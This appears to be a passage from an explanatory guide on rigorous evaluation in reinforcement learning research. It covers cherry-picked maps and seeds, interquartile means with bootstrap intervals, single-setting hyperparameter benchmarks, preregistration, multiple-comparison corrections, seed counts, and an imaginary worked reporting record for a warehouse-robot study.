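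Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reanalysed published results for four algorithms on 14 StarCraft maps and showed how easily the choice of maps can change a comparison. Over all 14 maps, QMIX beat VDN. On a subset of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a spread that many papers use, the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster. A reader would probably have thought this subset was balanced. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, found that the ranking of DQN and a later algorithm, Rainbow, also depends on which Atari games are included.

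### Choosing environments, baselines and seeds in advance

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises researchers to write down their set-up and the result they expect before running any experiments. It warns against changing environments and measures until the new algorithm wins, then presenting the winning combination as the hypothesis.

The guide recommends testing a baseline in an environment where its developers reported good results, using their settings. The developers had every reason to tune it well, so this protects against a weak baseline. In a robustness study the protection is only partial, because they probably tuned for normal conditions. The guide also recommends adding a random policy and, where possible, an "oracle" that has information the other agents lack. These show the range between failure and the best achievable score.

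Researchers can cherry-pick seeds as well as maps. The guide describes an attempt to reproduce a well-known result in which SAC beat an older algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated running robot. The original study used five runs. With 30 runs, SAC's average was lower and its results varied more. Adding a phase of random exploration that the original paper had not described brought the average back up, and keeping only the best five of the 30 seeds gave the closest match to the published graph. This does not prove that the original researchers selected seeds, but selection can inflate results. If scores are normally distributed, the best five of 30 will average about 1.4 standard deviations above the true mean. With better settings, DDPG was competitive with SAC when neither had the exploration phase.

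For the same reason, the guide tells researchers not to drop or replace a run when training breaks down, because the breakdown may be typical of the algorithm.

Gorsane and colleagues propose a protocol that leaves fewer choices to each paper's authors. Environment designers would name a minimum set of maps that everyone must use, and every baseline would get the same computing budget for tuning. By default, each algorithm gets ten training runs, with 32 test episodes after every 10,000 timesteps and 320 for the best policy found in training. One weakness is that the protocol scales returns using the lowest and highest in the comparison, so adding an algorithm can change the other algorithms' scores.

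Papers should report the settings of each map or game as well as its name, because the settings can differ. In Atari games with several lives, for example, one option determines whether losing a life ends the episode. Castro shows that this option can greatly affect an agent's score. It is on by default in two popular software libraries and off in two others.

### Intervals and averages from a few runs

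Most deep reinforcement learning papers compare averages from a few training runs without reporting how uncertain those averages are. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The usual summary, the median score over games, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. For one algorithm, using five runs instead of 100 shifted the expected median by more than a third of that algorithm's lead over a rival.

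"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs per task, the evaluator sorts all $MN$ scores, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. This prevents a few extreme scores from dominating the result, as they can with an ordinary mean. The interquartile mean also varies less between samples than the median does.

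To show the uncertainty, they use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task, draw $N$ scores at random from its $N$ runs, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In a test on one of the five algorithms, this procedure's intervals were accurate with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

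These tools reduce the risk of mistaking luck for progress, but they don't protect against cherry-picked maps. The bootstrap resamples runs only within the tasks the researchers chose to include, so in the twelve-map example it would put a convincing confidence interval around the false gain of 5.9 points.

The interquartile mean can also leave out the worst results, as with the Overcooked partners. Suppose a policy has five runs in each of four environments and scores 80 on every run in three of them and 0 on every run in the fourth. Its mean is 60, but its interquartile mean is 80, because the five zeros are the lowest quarter of the scores, which the interquartile mean excludes. Evaluators should publish the interquartile mean alongside the worst environments' scores or a performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend.

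### One setting for all environments

Tuning an algorithm separately for each environment creates another opportunity for selection. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, require each algorithm to use a single setting everywhere. The researchers first run every setting a few times in every environment. They then convert each result $x$ in environment $E$ to the share of all results there that it beats:

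$$S_E(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[r_i < x]$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the results of every algorithm and setting in that environment. The researchers choose the setting with the highest average across environments and run it again with many new seeds.

Requiring one hyperparameter setting for all environments exposes algorithms that need different settings for different tasks. DeepQ, a simple relative of DQN, looked reliable when tuned separately for each of six small environments. With one setting for all six, it did worse than choosing actions at random in two of them.

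To compare their single-setting benchmark with separate tuning, Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms 250 times with every setting, then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing from these results. With separate tuning, 47% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly on the Acrobot task when they used three runs per setting, and 22% did with 30 runs. With the single-setting benchmark, all 10,000 papers got the overall ranking right after three tuning runs.

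The comparison favours the new rule, because an overall ranking is easier to get right than a ranking on one task. The simulated papers that followed the rule also had 250 final runs to score the chosen setting. The rule still used fewer processor-hours (about 1,760) than separate tuning with ten runs (2,210).

Evaluators could apply the same idea to perturbations by requiring each method to use one setting across noise, delay and changes in friction. This would stop researchers from presenting several specialized versions of a method as one robust method, but they could still choose favourable environments or perturbations.

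### How often researchers follow such rules

Gorsane and colleagues surveyed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published between 2016 and 2022, and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from the rest of 2022. The share of papers that stated the number of evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, although with so few papers the fall could be due to chance. A fifth of the new papers didn't report how they combined their scores. One improvement was that fewer researchers used the easy StarCraft maps.

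More recent evidence comes mainly from work on language models. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) inspected 50 popular software repositories for training and testing agents. None showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the headline score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most of them reported baseline scores well below the official ones, which made the reported improvements hard to judge.

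Researchers have adopted some of the statistical advice. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, calls the interquartile mean with bootstrap intervals the "community accepted" approach in its conference checklist, though its experiments use only five seeds. These surveys can't show how often researchers choose maps after seeing the results, because finished papers rarely contain the evidence.

### Registering the plan and holding environments back

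Registration provides evidence of what researchers planned in advance. Before the first run, they write down the candidate environments, the rule for including them, the perturbations, the baselines, the main score and the number of seeds. They then deposit the plan somewhere that records the date and keeps the original.

*StructRL* (2026), for example, kept a specification file with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. The researchers added one version of their method after the first ten runs had started but before evaluating any results, and reported it only descriptively. They also changed an automatic selection rule twice after it failed, and state that the final rule is "a test only on its new seeds". For one part of the study, they report every run on the planned list. A checksum proves little if researchers can replace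 it unnoticed, so they should publish it or give it to someone else before they start.

A registered plan can still be unfair, because researchers who already know from pilot runs that their method does well on three maps can register only those three. The plan should therefore list every candidate environment and disclose any earlier results on each.

Keeping some environments hidden gives stronger protection. Gorsane and colleagues endorse a 2011 proposal by Whiteson and others to tune on one sample of environments and run the final test on a separate sample from the same family. If someone else holds the second sample and runs the frozen policies, the developers cannot adjust their method to it or leave out bad results. The Melting Pot contest showed that the organizer must also limit the number of entries. If a team submits three equally good policies and each score has a standard error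 of 5 points, the best score will be about 4.2 points too high on average.

The set of environments used for tuning must not be too small. When Patterson and colleagues chose settings on two randomly selected environments and then tested on all six, the ranking of the algorithms varied greatly depending on which two were selected, even with 100 tuning runs per setting.

### Counting every comparison

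Researchers who report all twelve maps can still mislead themselves by looking for individual wins. If they test each map at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With twelve maps, each test uses a level of $0.05/12 \approx 0.42\%$. A difference with a standard error of 5 points must then exceed 14.3 points, instead of 9.8, to be statistically significant. Researchers must divide by the number of maps they examined. If they examined twelve, reported three and divided by three, the chance of at least one false difference among the twelve would be about 18%.

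Bonferroni is strict when there are hundreds of comparisons, as in a large perturbation suite. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers control of the false discovery rate as an alternative, which limits the expected share of false results among those the researchers declare real. In the standard procedure, they sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest $k$ for which

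$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

They then accept the first $k$ results. This procedure suits a broad search for weaknesses that researchers will check again later. For a claim that one method is better overall, it is simpler to name one main score in advance, such as the average over all twelve maps, and test only that.

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because the tests reduce results to a yes or no and can make a trivial difference look important. Researchers who report confidence intervals instead still need a correction if they compare many of them. With twelve maps, a Bonferroni correction would replace each 95% interval with a wider 99.6% interval.

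### Freedom, cost and tuning to the rules

Registration still allows unplanned analysis, so researchers can try things, which is often the only way to discover what matters. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), for example, labels any unregistered analysis as exploratory. Researchers who find an unexpected pattern can then test it as a hypothesis on fresh seeds. A search for failures needs even less restriction, since a reproducible crash is real however the evaluator found it. The rules matter when researchers claim that crashes are common or that one method has fewer of them.

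Cost is a more serious difficulty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates how many seeds each method needs for a comparison to detect a true difference $\Delta$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where the two $z$ values depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm and a missed difference. With $\sigma$ at 5 points, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds per method, 3 points needs 44 and 2 points needs 99. Few groups can train a large model 99 times.

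However, averaging over many tasks reduces the number of seeds needed on each, and the first few extra seeds help the most. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. *Empirical Design* compares groups that still cannot run enough seeds to a laboratory that can afford only one rat, which should do different research instead of an experiment on one rat. For many groups, that means using a smaller environment. An engineer who must test one expensive robot does not have this option, but can still publish the few runs with a wide interval and make no claim about small differences. Listing the excluded maps takes almost no effort, however many runs there are.

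A rule that fixes the test environments can also lead researchers to overfit to them. By 2021, the best algorithms won nearly every battle on most of the popular StarCraft maps, and Gorsane and colleagues ask how far researchers had overfitted to those maps. A compulsory set stops authors from choosing their own maps but lets everyone tune to the same ones. Fixing the procedure for drawing maps, and drawing new ones for each final test, avoids much of this tuning. However, results from different draws are harder to compare, so a small permanent set is still useful for tracking progress.

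### A reporting record for one study

The following record is for an imaginary study of whether a new training method makes warehouse robots more robust to noisy cameras than PPO does. Masters and colleagues propose publishing each score with a "drops manifest", a list of what the score leaves out. The record extends this idea to environments and choices.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pool considered | All eight layouts, A to H, in version 2.1 of the simulator, with default settings. Pilot runs used layout D only. |
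| Rule for inclusion | Keep a layout if a scripted planner, which is not in the comparison, succeeds in at least 50 of 100 episodes with the camera noise. |
| Exclusions | G: the planner succeeded in 0 episodes because a shelf blocks the loading bay. H: the simulator crashed in 9 of 20 training runs. The researchers dropped H before opening any scores, and the appendix gives the 11 completed runs. |
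| Baseline and tuning | PPO and the new method each got 40 settings with three seeds per setting, on four separate layouts. The researchers chose one setting per method by success rate with noise. |
| Perturbation | Random camera noise at one strength, fixed in the plan. |
| Seeds and episodes | Ten new training seeds per method and layout, with 100 normal and 100 noisy episodes per trained policy. |
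| Failed runs | Training broke down in 2 of 120 runs, both with the new method on layout E. Their scores are in the averages. |
| Main score | Difference in success rate with noise, averaged equally over the included layouts. |
| Choices made after seeing results | Dividing the layouts into narrow aisles (A, B, C) and wide aisles (D, E, F). Adding a test with stronger noise. Both are exploratory. |

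The researchers registered everything except the exclusion of H and the choices in the last row. The scores below are success rates in percent.

| Layout | PPO: normal | PPO: noise | New method: normal | New method: noise | Difference with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 61 | 93 | 70 | +9 |
| B | 91 | 58 | 92 | 66 | +8 |
| C | 88 | 49 | 90 | 58 | +9 |
| D | 96 | 72 | 95 | 71 | −1 |
| E | 83 | 55 | 81 | 51 | −4 |
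| F | 45 | 30 | 47 | 33 | +3 |
| Average | 82.8 | 54.2 | 83.0 | 58.2 | +4.0 |

The 95% interval for the average difference runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points. Layout F stays in the study even though both methods do badly there, because the inclusion rule depends on the planner, not on PPO's normal score.

Reporting only layouts A, B and C would have shown a gain of 8.7 points, more than twice the average gain over all six. The new method may be better in narrow aisles, but the researchers thought of that explanation after seeing the scores. To test it, they would need new narrow and wide layouts as well as new seeds, because another run on the same six could not show whether aisle width or some other feature of A, B and C caused the larger gain.
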